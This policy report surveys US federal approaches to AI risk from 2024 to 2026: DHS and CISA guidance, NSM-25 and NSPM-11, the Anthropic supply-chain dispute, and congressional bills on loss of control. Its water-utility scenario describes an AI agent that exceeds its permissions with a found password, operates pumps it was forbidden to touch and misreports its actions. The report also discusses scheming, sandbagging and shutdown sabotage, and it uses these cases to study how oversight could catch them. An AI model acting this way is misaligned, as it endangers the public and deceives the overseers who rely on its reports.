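DHS had already written a separate report, under Executive Order 14110, on how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in April 2024, and the department published it in June, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Experts from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and independent testing firms contributed. The report concentrates on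 chemical and biological weapons, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

The report mainly warns that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland", because it could improve attackers' ability to devise and carry out CBRN attacks. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the passage. In GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the WMD office, said AI would lower barriers to entry "for all actors, including malign actors". She also wanted to preserve AI's benefits for chemistry and biology, where knowledge that helps a terrorist choose a toxin may also help a hospital treat it.

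ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* says the DHS report also considered how AI combines with limitations in American biological and chemical security rules. This points to remedies outside AI, such as the screening of synthetic DNA purchases that Executive Order 14110 had encouraged.

The infrastructure guidelines are poorly suited to biological attacks planned with AI. If a chatbot helped someone plan to release a virus in an airport, the release would count as an attack using AI. But the virus would harm people far beyond the transportation system, and the airport's managers have no influence over the chatbot. The November framework dealt with this better because it gave duties to AI developers as well as infrastructure operators.

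### AI among the global catastrophes

A third DHS project of 2024 examined global risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to organize a study of existential and global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reports that the act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization".

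DHS and FEMA asked a research center that RAND runs for the department to study six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, and rapid and severe climate change. RAND (2024) published the result at the end of October. AI was included because the agencies requested it, although no AI disaster of comparable size had ever happened.

RAND assessed what kinds of catastrophe AI might lead to. AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage. It could disrupt the social, economic, governmental and infrastructure systems that people depend on. It could also lead to "global human disempowerment", in which humanity loses the power to direct its future. RAND also considered how quickly AI might improve and how the risk might change over the following decade.

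The other hazards are easier to separate and, in some cases, to measure. Astronomers can count large asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can estimate from old deposits how often supervolcanoes erupt. These natural risks barely change in ten years. The risk from AI depends on machines nobody has built yet and on how people use them, so past frequency is little help in estimating it. AI risk also overlaps with the other hazards. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus, the resulting pandemic would belong under two headings, and adding up the six risks would count it twice.

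The RAND assessment includes human disempowerment and disruption of economic and governmental systems, which the department's guidelines for infrastructure leave out. Disempowerment is close to loss of control, but it could also happen gradually as people hand over decisions to machines that never disobey them. Disruption of economic and governmental systems can be a structural risk. The omission is understandable, since the manager of a water plant can do very little about human disempowerment. But the agency that advises the manager had been told about both risks and did not turn the findings into practical measures.

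RAND has continued this work in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts on how to prevent AI catastrophes, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They described the effectiveness of existing safeguards as uncertain.

### What lasted into 2026

When DHS launched the November framework, Trump had won the election and promised to repeal the order behind it. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, told reporters that the framework "will endure" and that he hoped the board would too, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. But in January 2025 the department's new leadership ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which left the board without members.

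The revocation of Executive Order 14110 that month ended the requirement for annual assessments of AI risks to each sector, days before the second round was due. A 2021 statute still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general. The guidelines and the framework were always voluntary, so companies could continue to follow them, but DHS no longer had a board of chief executives to promote them.

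CISA kept working on the subject. On 3 December 2025 it published guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six allied countries on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, turbines and traffic lights. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists ten kinds of risk. Cybersecurity is one. Most of the others would count as design failures under the 2024 guidelines:

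- poor training data
- drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change
- decisions that nobody can explain
- false alarms that distract operators
- staff who forget how to run the equipment by hand

The guidance is also firmer about what AI should not do than the 2024 documents are. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because such models can invent plausible but false information. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, since a problem can grow before anybody notices it. It also advises them to keep the ability to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

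CISA's example of a suitable use is a model that predicts industrial generator failures 30 days in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, which is expensive but safe. The guidance recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI permanent access to that network. An intruder who took over the model could then make bad recommendations but could not operate the generator.

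CISA says much less here about attackers who use AI, noting mainly that such attacks will increase. Other federal work covers them, including the vulnerability clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 of 2026. A December 2025 NIST draft divides AI and cybersecurity into securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. DHS's two attack categories correspond to the first and last. The draft has no separate heading for design failures because it is about cybersecurity.

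On 7 April 2026, NIST announced a profile, or version, of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile will help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell developers what they need. These needs include systems that fail safely, explain their recommendations, and lose performance gradually while alerting a human. Examples include robots with backup safety systems and AI agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves within tested "guardrails".

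Sheh and Stanley list a need for deterministic behavior, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. This aim will be hard to meet. According to CISA's guidance, engineers usually build randomness into language models so that their answers vary. An operator can turn off much of that randomness, but a small change in the wording of a request may still change the answer. NIST may have to settle for ordinary, predictable software that checks whatever the agent proposes and blocks anything outside safe limits.

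### An agent that acts against instructions

Suppose a city's water utility asks an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill. The agent may read sensor data and file maintenance requests, but its instructions forbid it to operate the pumps. It finds an engineer's password in an old file, logs in and lowers the water pressure at night, which saves electricity. It then reports that it only rescheduled some repairs. Low pressure can let contaminated groundwater seep into the pipes, and firefighters may find too little water in the hydrants.

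Nobody attacked the utility or its AI, which leaves failure in design and implementation as the only category for this incident. CISA's December 2023 version of this category covers deficiencies that cause "unintended behavior", and the agent's behavior was unintended. The utility had also planned badly by leaving a password where the agent could find it. If autonomy is a kind of design failure, an agent that exceeds its authority seems a clear case.

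The remedies suggested by the sector agencies fit less well. They include checking data and models, having people monitor automated processes, and writing policies on the use of AI. These work for the sepsis software, which makes the same mistakes in a test as on the ward and does not hide them. But the water agent might behave perfectly in a test where it could not find a password. A person who monitored it by reading its reports would not find out what it had done, and the utility's records would show an engineer changing the pressure.

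CISA's 2025 guidance would have helped more, even though it was written with hackers and errors in mind. It suggests letting data flow only out of the control network, which would have made the password useless to an agent outside it. It also suggests checking AI against independent sensors, and a pressure gauge that the agent could not alter would have exposed the false report. The guidance recommends logging an AI's actions under a separate identity, but this fails if the agent uses someone else's.

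None of these measures shows in advance whether an agent will break a rule that blocks its goal. Finding out requires the kind of test MIRI had urged on NIST, in this case one that leaves a useful password within the agent's reach. The developer is better placed to run such tests than a city water department. The closest duty in the November framework is to evaluate alignment with human-centric values, which a developer could satisfy by checking only that a chatbot is polite.

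The category also depends on facts that investigators may not have at first. If a supplier's email contained hidden instructions to lower the pressure, the same event would be an attack on an AI system. If the agent had used the password to enter a neighboring town's network, that town would see an intrusion by AI and defend itself as it would against any hacker, even though no person had launched an attack. The two utilities would file their incidents under different headings, and CISA might not realize that one agent had caused both.

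DHS could address disobedience by AI systems within its three existing categories by listing it as a separate kind of design failure, with its own tests and its own line in incident reports. NIST could do the same in its infrastructure profile, since it already expects operators to use agents with tested guardrails. Those tests would be more informative if they gave the agent a reason to get around the guardrails.

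## National security memoranda of 2024 and 2026: capability tests and prohibited uses

Homeland Security left developers to test whether an AI system might act dangerously on its own. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25 and dated 24 October 2024, ordered the government to run some of those tests. It also led to rules for AI in national security systems, which OMB's rules don't cover. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

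### Who was to test for what

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the government's main contact for companies that build frontier models. The institute would run unclassified tests, and agencies with access to secret information would run classified ones.

| Tester | Subject | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | Test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
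| NSA | Cyberattacks | Develop fast classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up hacking | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological risks | Develop tests, then evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | 21 February and 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department, DHS and AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological threats | Plan classified tests, with an Energy Department pilot project to follow | 22 May and 21 July 2025 |

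Classified tests are necessary because a tester has to know whether a model's answer is right. If a model describes a nuclear bomb, only someone with access to real designs can tell whether the bomb would work. The Energy Department was to examine models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make them more capable. The officials planning the chemical and biological tests had to make sure nobody mistook the tests for a weapons program.

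Companies could decline to take part. If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend safeguards, but it could not block the release. All the testing deadlines fell after Biden left office.

### Models that act alone or build other models

Two of the capabilities on the institute's list go beyond helping human attackers. Testers were to assess whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". "Such capabilities" include help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, as well as autonomous malicious behavior.

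Executive Order 14110 had named CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control as risks, and had asked companies for any test results on self-replication. NSM-25 went beyond self-replication to cover a model that produces a more dangerous model. For example, a model that knows little biology could pass every test of its own weapons knowledge but still be able to gather research on viruses, fine-tune an openly available model on it and put the result online. People could then end up using a dangerous model that no tester has seen.

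The phrase about malicious behavior could refer to misuse, in which a criminal gives an AI agent a goal and leaves it to do the rest, or to misalignment, in which the agent chooses a harmful course that nobody wanted. A capability test covers both because the agent needs the same skills in each case. It does not show whether a model tends to behave badly without instructions.

NSM-25 adopted the order's definitions but was also weaker than the order in one respect, because its list of capabilities to test left out evading human control through deception. The institute had to write guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but the guidance did not have to cover autonomy.

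### Prohibited uses

For the government's own AI, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) supplied the detailed rules. It came out with NSM-25 as a counterpart to OMB's M-24-10. Agencies could not use AI in national security systems "with the intent or purpose" to:

- profile, target or track people solely for exercising their legal rights
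- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion
- infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
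- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning to readers
- remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Several of these prohibitions were conditional. For example, an agency could use AI to estimate casualties if it tested the system and supervised it properly. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that blanket bans were rare, and that the nuclear clause restated a longstanding American policy. But the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* pointed out that agencies could not waive any of the prohibitions.

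The word "informing" extended the nuclear clause beyond the launch itself. For example, the military could use AI to detect an incoming missile attack from satellite readings, but a person had to stay involved before the alert influenced the president's decision. The clause did not specify how thoroughly that person must check the alert, and an officer with only minutes to decide might approve whatever the system reports. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* warns that commitments of this kind do not fully address the risks of putting AI into nuclear systems.

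### High-impact uses and nine risks

The framework also had a "high-impact" category. OMB adopted the same name for its civilian rules about five months later. AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to presume AI was high-impact when it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

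Two entries on the list concern catastrophic risks. One covers work with sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone might unintentionally turn into weapons. The other covers malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make the software operate unexpectedly, spread by itself, or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies could therefore deploy malicious software that spreads by itself, as long as they followed the required safeguards.

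These safeguards, such as risk assessments and realistic testing, were similar to those in M-24-10. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for instance if following it would do "exceptionally grave damage to national security". Autonomous weapons came under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

In assessing their systems, agencies had to take into account nine risks that Biden had listed in NSM-25:

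1. physical harm to people or property
2. harm to privacy
3. discrimination and bias
4. operators who do not understand a system's limits
5. lack of transparency
6. lack of accountability, including over-reliance on AI
7. data spillage, such as a model revealing classified training data
8. poor performance
9. deliberate manipulation and misuse by foreign states or other malicious actors

None of these risks clearly covers a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. "Poor performance" refers to systems that are inadequately trained or used in unsuitable settings, and a misaligned agent may perform very well. Biden wanted the AI Safety Institute to test companies' models for autonomous malicious behavior, but he did not name that danger among the risks of the government's own systems. Each agency, rather than the institute, had to evaluate the models it planned to use for national security.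 The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce most risks.

### What survived June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the 2024 framework but almost certainly rescinds it too, because the Biden White House wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old policy burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors.

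NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The bans on censorship and surveillance overlap with the 2024 list, while the ban on ideological bias resembles OMB's contract terms for language models. NSPM-11 does not repeat the 2024 list's specific limits on reading emotions, estimating casualties, deciding immigration cases or issuing AI-only intelligence reports. Some of these uses may still be illegal under the Constitution or other laws, which NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow.

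The nuclear clause is also missing, but its loss matters less because Congress had already addressed the issue in a statute, which a president cannot rescind. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for 2025 sets a policy of keeping human judgment over the use of nuclear weapons while allowing AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, summarizes a bill that would go further by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

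Trump ordered a new governance policy, due by 3 September 2026, that would determine the future of the high-impact category. The policy was to match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so officials could restore the category or leave it out. A classified annex and an update of Directive 3000.09 were due on the same date. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego credited the directive with ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within a set area and allow people to stop them. He feared that a weaker version would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

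NSPM-11 contains no list of dangerous capabilities to replace the one in NSM-25. In it, Trump ordered standard tests for the AI that national security agencies use. Three days earlier, he had addressed the cyber capabilities of new frontier models in Executive Order 14409. Agencies may still test whether companies' models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, but NSPM-11 does not direct them to.

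### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

All AI that national security agencies adopt must have these four properties. Suppose an AI agent plans supply flights to a military base.

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. In an ordinary week, the agent sends the right cargo on time.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The agent still makes sensible plans when an enemy jams its communications.
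- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". If the commander ranks medicine above fuel, the agent adopts that priority.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". Staff can see what the agent has ordered and cancel it.

The last two properties come closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the 2024 list of nine risks. An agent that secretly pursued its own objective would fail the test of steerability, and one that hid its actions would be hard to monitor. Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on all four properties.

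However, the memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers only degraded performance and the loss or leakage of data. If the agent delivered every crate on time by using a password it had no permission to use, that might not count as an incident.

### Control over the company

Under NSM-25 and its framework, controlling AI mainly meant having people supervise it and preventing agencies from abusing it. NSPM-11 keeps human supervision but also treats the company that made the system as a threat. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

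This rule followed a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to compel it to provide Claude without those restrictions. He then made the designation under two procurement statutes.

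On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the designation under the first statute, calling it unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the court found that the company had no such access and that its limits on military use were purely contractual. The government then relied on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models". Lawfare had argued that the statute did not fit the dispute because Congress wrote it in 2011 to address covert sabotage.

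On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, a 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, and the company remained a designated supply-chain risk under the 2018 law.

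A developer's training influences how a model behaves after delivery, even if the developer has no access to it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A commander who needs an answer may not care whether a refusal comes from the developer's policy or from a fault. The problem is not unique to Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that the company's technology is itself no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

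### The case for each approach

A list of prohibited uses is valuable because the law may allow things that are dangerous. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that the law was not written to address. A government that promises only to obey the law has not ruled out such surveillance. A list is also easier for junior staff to apply than a general duty to respect civil liberties. Officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that clear limits would help agencies adopt AI faster. Testing models before release adds protection because it may show that a model endangers the public, even if no agency ever buys it.

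The case for the 2026 approach is that an elected government, unlike a software company, is accountable for how it fights a war. Troops could die if a supplier withdrew a system during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Contract requirements are also easier to enforce than voluntary tests. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former national security officials gave separate assessments. Vinh Nguyen saw the ban on "kill switches" as a way to manage dependence on technology the government cannot build itself. Michael Horowitz found more continuity than change, since both presidents held commanders responsible for the AI they use.

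Nguyen also thought the memorandum left open who decides what is lawful, and wanted Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law. Horowitz doubted that many people would trust this White House to hold itself accountable. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center dismissed the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as "lip service".

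The military's need for dependable suppliers does not explain why the specific prohibitions had to be removed. The government could forbid a company to switch off a targeting system and still require officers to check the system's casualty estimates. The rule on suppliers also creates a safety risk. A developer may be the first to learn, perhaps from tests on a civilian version, that its model has started to deceive users, but it would need the government's approval before making a material change to the military version.

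## Congress: the risk lists of 2024 and the bills that followed

Only Congress can write risk categories that bind companies and that a new president cannot revoke. Its members published three documents on AI risk in 2024, and by July 2026 they had drafted bills that would legally define some of those risks. None had become law by September 2026.

### Four extreme risks

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. It covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, all of which are forms of misuse. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, quotes Romney as wanting to stop foreign adversaries and "bad actors" from using advanced AI to cause widespread harm.

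The framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110. The models would also have to be general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators left out the order's lower threshold for biology models, so the bioengineering clause probably covered no biology model that existed in 2024.

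The senators proposed duties at three points:

1. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big purchases and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones.
2. Developers would notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft.
3. Developers would need a license before release. A low-risk model might get one for open release, and a riskier model only for vetted customers or limited public use.

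This went much further than Biden's order, which only required companies to report.

The senators left open who would issue the licenses. Congress could create a body to coordinate several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. It could choose the Commerce Department, which has NIST and the export control bureau, or the Energy Department, which has experience handling nuclear secrets. It could also set up a new agency, because frontier models pose risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

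MIRI welcomed the proposal but asked for a wider scope. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that autonomous systems that people struggle to control could cause a catastrophe even if their users mean well. Because the senators wanted licensing decisions to be based only on the four risks, an examiner who saw a model sabotage its own shutdown would have had no grounds to refuse a license. The oversight body could still have included the problem in its reports to Congress on new risks.

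### The Senate roadmap

Romney and the other three senators had addressed their framework to the leaders of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The group had held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the fall of 2023, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). On 15 May 2024, the group published its own 31-page *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

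The roadmap has eight sections, as Stimers, Wooten and Serafino (2024), in *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap*, noted. They cover:

- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses of AI
- elections and democracy
- privacy and liability
- transparency and intellectual property
- safeguards against AI risks
- national security

The working group did not present this order as a ranking, but its largest request was at least $32 billion a year for innovation. According to *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024), the group proposed no comprehensive AI law. In most of its recommendations, it asks Senate committees to consider or develop something.

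The roadmap addresses CBRN weapons partly by calling for money for the Defense, Homeland Security and Energy departments to assess and reduce threats that AI makes worse. The working group also took up artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators acknowledged that experts do not agree on a definition. They asked committees to write a better one, estimate how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, and base policy on the answers. Unlike NIST, they included a speculative risk despite the lack of evidence.

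On testing, the working group favored sorting systems by capability rather than by computing power or use. It asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before release, and to consider substitute measures for capabilities that nobody can yet test directly. This was a reasonable start, but it left the hardest question, which test results should stop a release, to committees with no deadline for answering it.

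Civil rights and consumer groups objected in a shadow report that the senators had asked for billions of dollars for AI development but few enforceable protections for people whom biased systems were already harming in areas such as hiring, housing and policing. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* also found few calls for explicit guardrails, although the working group did support a federal privacy law and a review of how existing rules apply to AI. The critics were right that the roadmap would not have stopped a biased system, and it would not have stopped a model that helped with weapons either. Some members of Congress later pursued the issue in a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. It would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*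 (2026).

### The House task force

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. It had 24 members, half from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Its report of 17 December 2024 is 253 pages long and contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, as Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, noted. (Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85 recommendations.)

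Some chapters concern the government itself, such as those on federal use of AI, national security, and whether federal law should override state law. Others cover privacy, civil rights, intellectual property, content authenticity, research and standards, education and the workforce, energy and data centers, and open and closed systems. The rest cover small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services.

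The task force's report has no chapter on catastrophic risk or loss of control. The task force came closest in its chapter on open and closed systems, where it considered whether freely available models add to CBRN threats. That question concerns access to models, but loss of control can happen with a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

One of the task force's guiding principles was to identify whether an AI issue is new. Loss of control is new by almost any standard, so by that principle it needed more attention from Congress than old problems that agencies already have laws to address, such as lending discrimination.

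### Risks that cross committees

Congress divides its work among committees by subject, and a bill goes to every committee whose subject it touches. Recommendations for agriculture are useful to the agriculture committee because it knows the industry and oversees the department that would carry them out. This is a good reason to sort AI by policy area, and such sorting suits most uses of AI. For example, a faulty diagnostic tool is mainly a healthcare problem, and the Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices.

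The arrangement works less well when one danger crosses several subjects. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus and orders the DNA from a commercial supplier. One committee may handle the supplier, another the standards for testing chatbots, and others the defense and homeland security response. Each can do its job well without any of them considering whether the developer should have released the chatbot. Committees are even less likely to take up a model's escape from its developer's control, because until the model does damage, its escape doesn't resemble their usual work.

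Structural risks can also be missed because they span several committees' jurisdictions. For example, fear of competitors could lead companies to release models too early, the resulting harm could be a cyberattack, and the remedy could require an agreement with China.

The Romney framework avoided this problem because its sponsors started from the harms and then asked who should oversee them. But they did so by choosing only four harms, and they still needed a committee to take up their bill.

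### From lists to legal definitions

All four of the following texts use the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they name different dangers.

| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Great American AI Act, draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main dangers | CBRN and cyber threats | Loss of control, scheming, use by adversaries as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, erosion of liberties and markets | Help with CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evasion of control | The same, plus help with cyber weapons |
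| Who would run it | New office in Commerce | Energy Department | CAISI | New under secretary of Commerce |
| Latest known status | Expired | In a Senate committee | Not introduced in this form | In House committees |

Pending bills expire when a Congress ends. The first bill's sponsors introduced it about two weeks before their Congress ended, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on the second bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

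Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026. Many observers expected it to fail because some companies and members of Congress opposed it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July the two sponsors revised the draft's rules for frontier models and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The current Congress ends in January 2027.

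### A power to block releases

The four senators and Maggie Hassan based the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on the April framework. They chose the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models and replaced the license with a veto. A developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and submit the results. The office would have up to 90 days to review them and could prohibit the release if CBRN or cyber risks remained "insufficiently mitigated". The developer could appeal. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

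The evaluation would compare a model's dangers with a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. Because the office would compare each new model with a world that had no frontier models, danger could not build up through a series of small increases, as it can under NTIA's marginal-risk test. But the office might block a model for giving help that criminals could already get from competing models.

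The senators also wrote the framework's narrow scope into the bill. The head of the office "may not require" the evaluations to test for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. The definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in relation to those risks. Loss of control could have appeared in the office's study of new risks, due every two years. Because frontier models improve every few months, the study would often have described models that companies had already replaced.

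### Loss of control in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, put loss of control first in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Energy Department would estimate how likely each advanced model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system does any of the following:

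- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the item about oversight and shutdown closely matches the usual meaning of loss of control, and the others are much broader. For example, a model that writes 300 words when asked for a 200-word summary has acted contrary to its instructions. The senators attached the phrase about harm to humanity only to the last item, though a court might apply it to the whole list because that item begins with "otherwise". Under a literal reading, every model on the market would be almost certain to have an adverse incident, so testers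 would have to invent their own scale of severity.

The separate definition of "scheming behavior" is better. It covers an AI system that deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities or objectives. This includes deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, a deception that capability tests alone may not catch. The AI agent that used a stolen password to lower a city's water pressure, and then lied about it, would meet both definitions. The five senators' 2024 bill would not have required anyone to test for such behavior.

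Hawley and Blumenthal also counted a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an adverse incident, which brings structural risk into a testing program. Such erosion seems hard for testers to measure. A laboratory can test whether a model can do an accountant's work, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs depends on employers, prices and what other models can do.

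Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day for violations. But once a company had cooperated, it could release the model whatever the tests found. The department would write a report with recommended safeguards and, within 360 days, give Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

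That plan could include licensing. The department would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The White House later asked Congress to adopt "super intelligence" as the name for all AI, which would make the term more confusing.

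### The White House's seven headings

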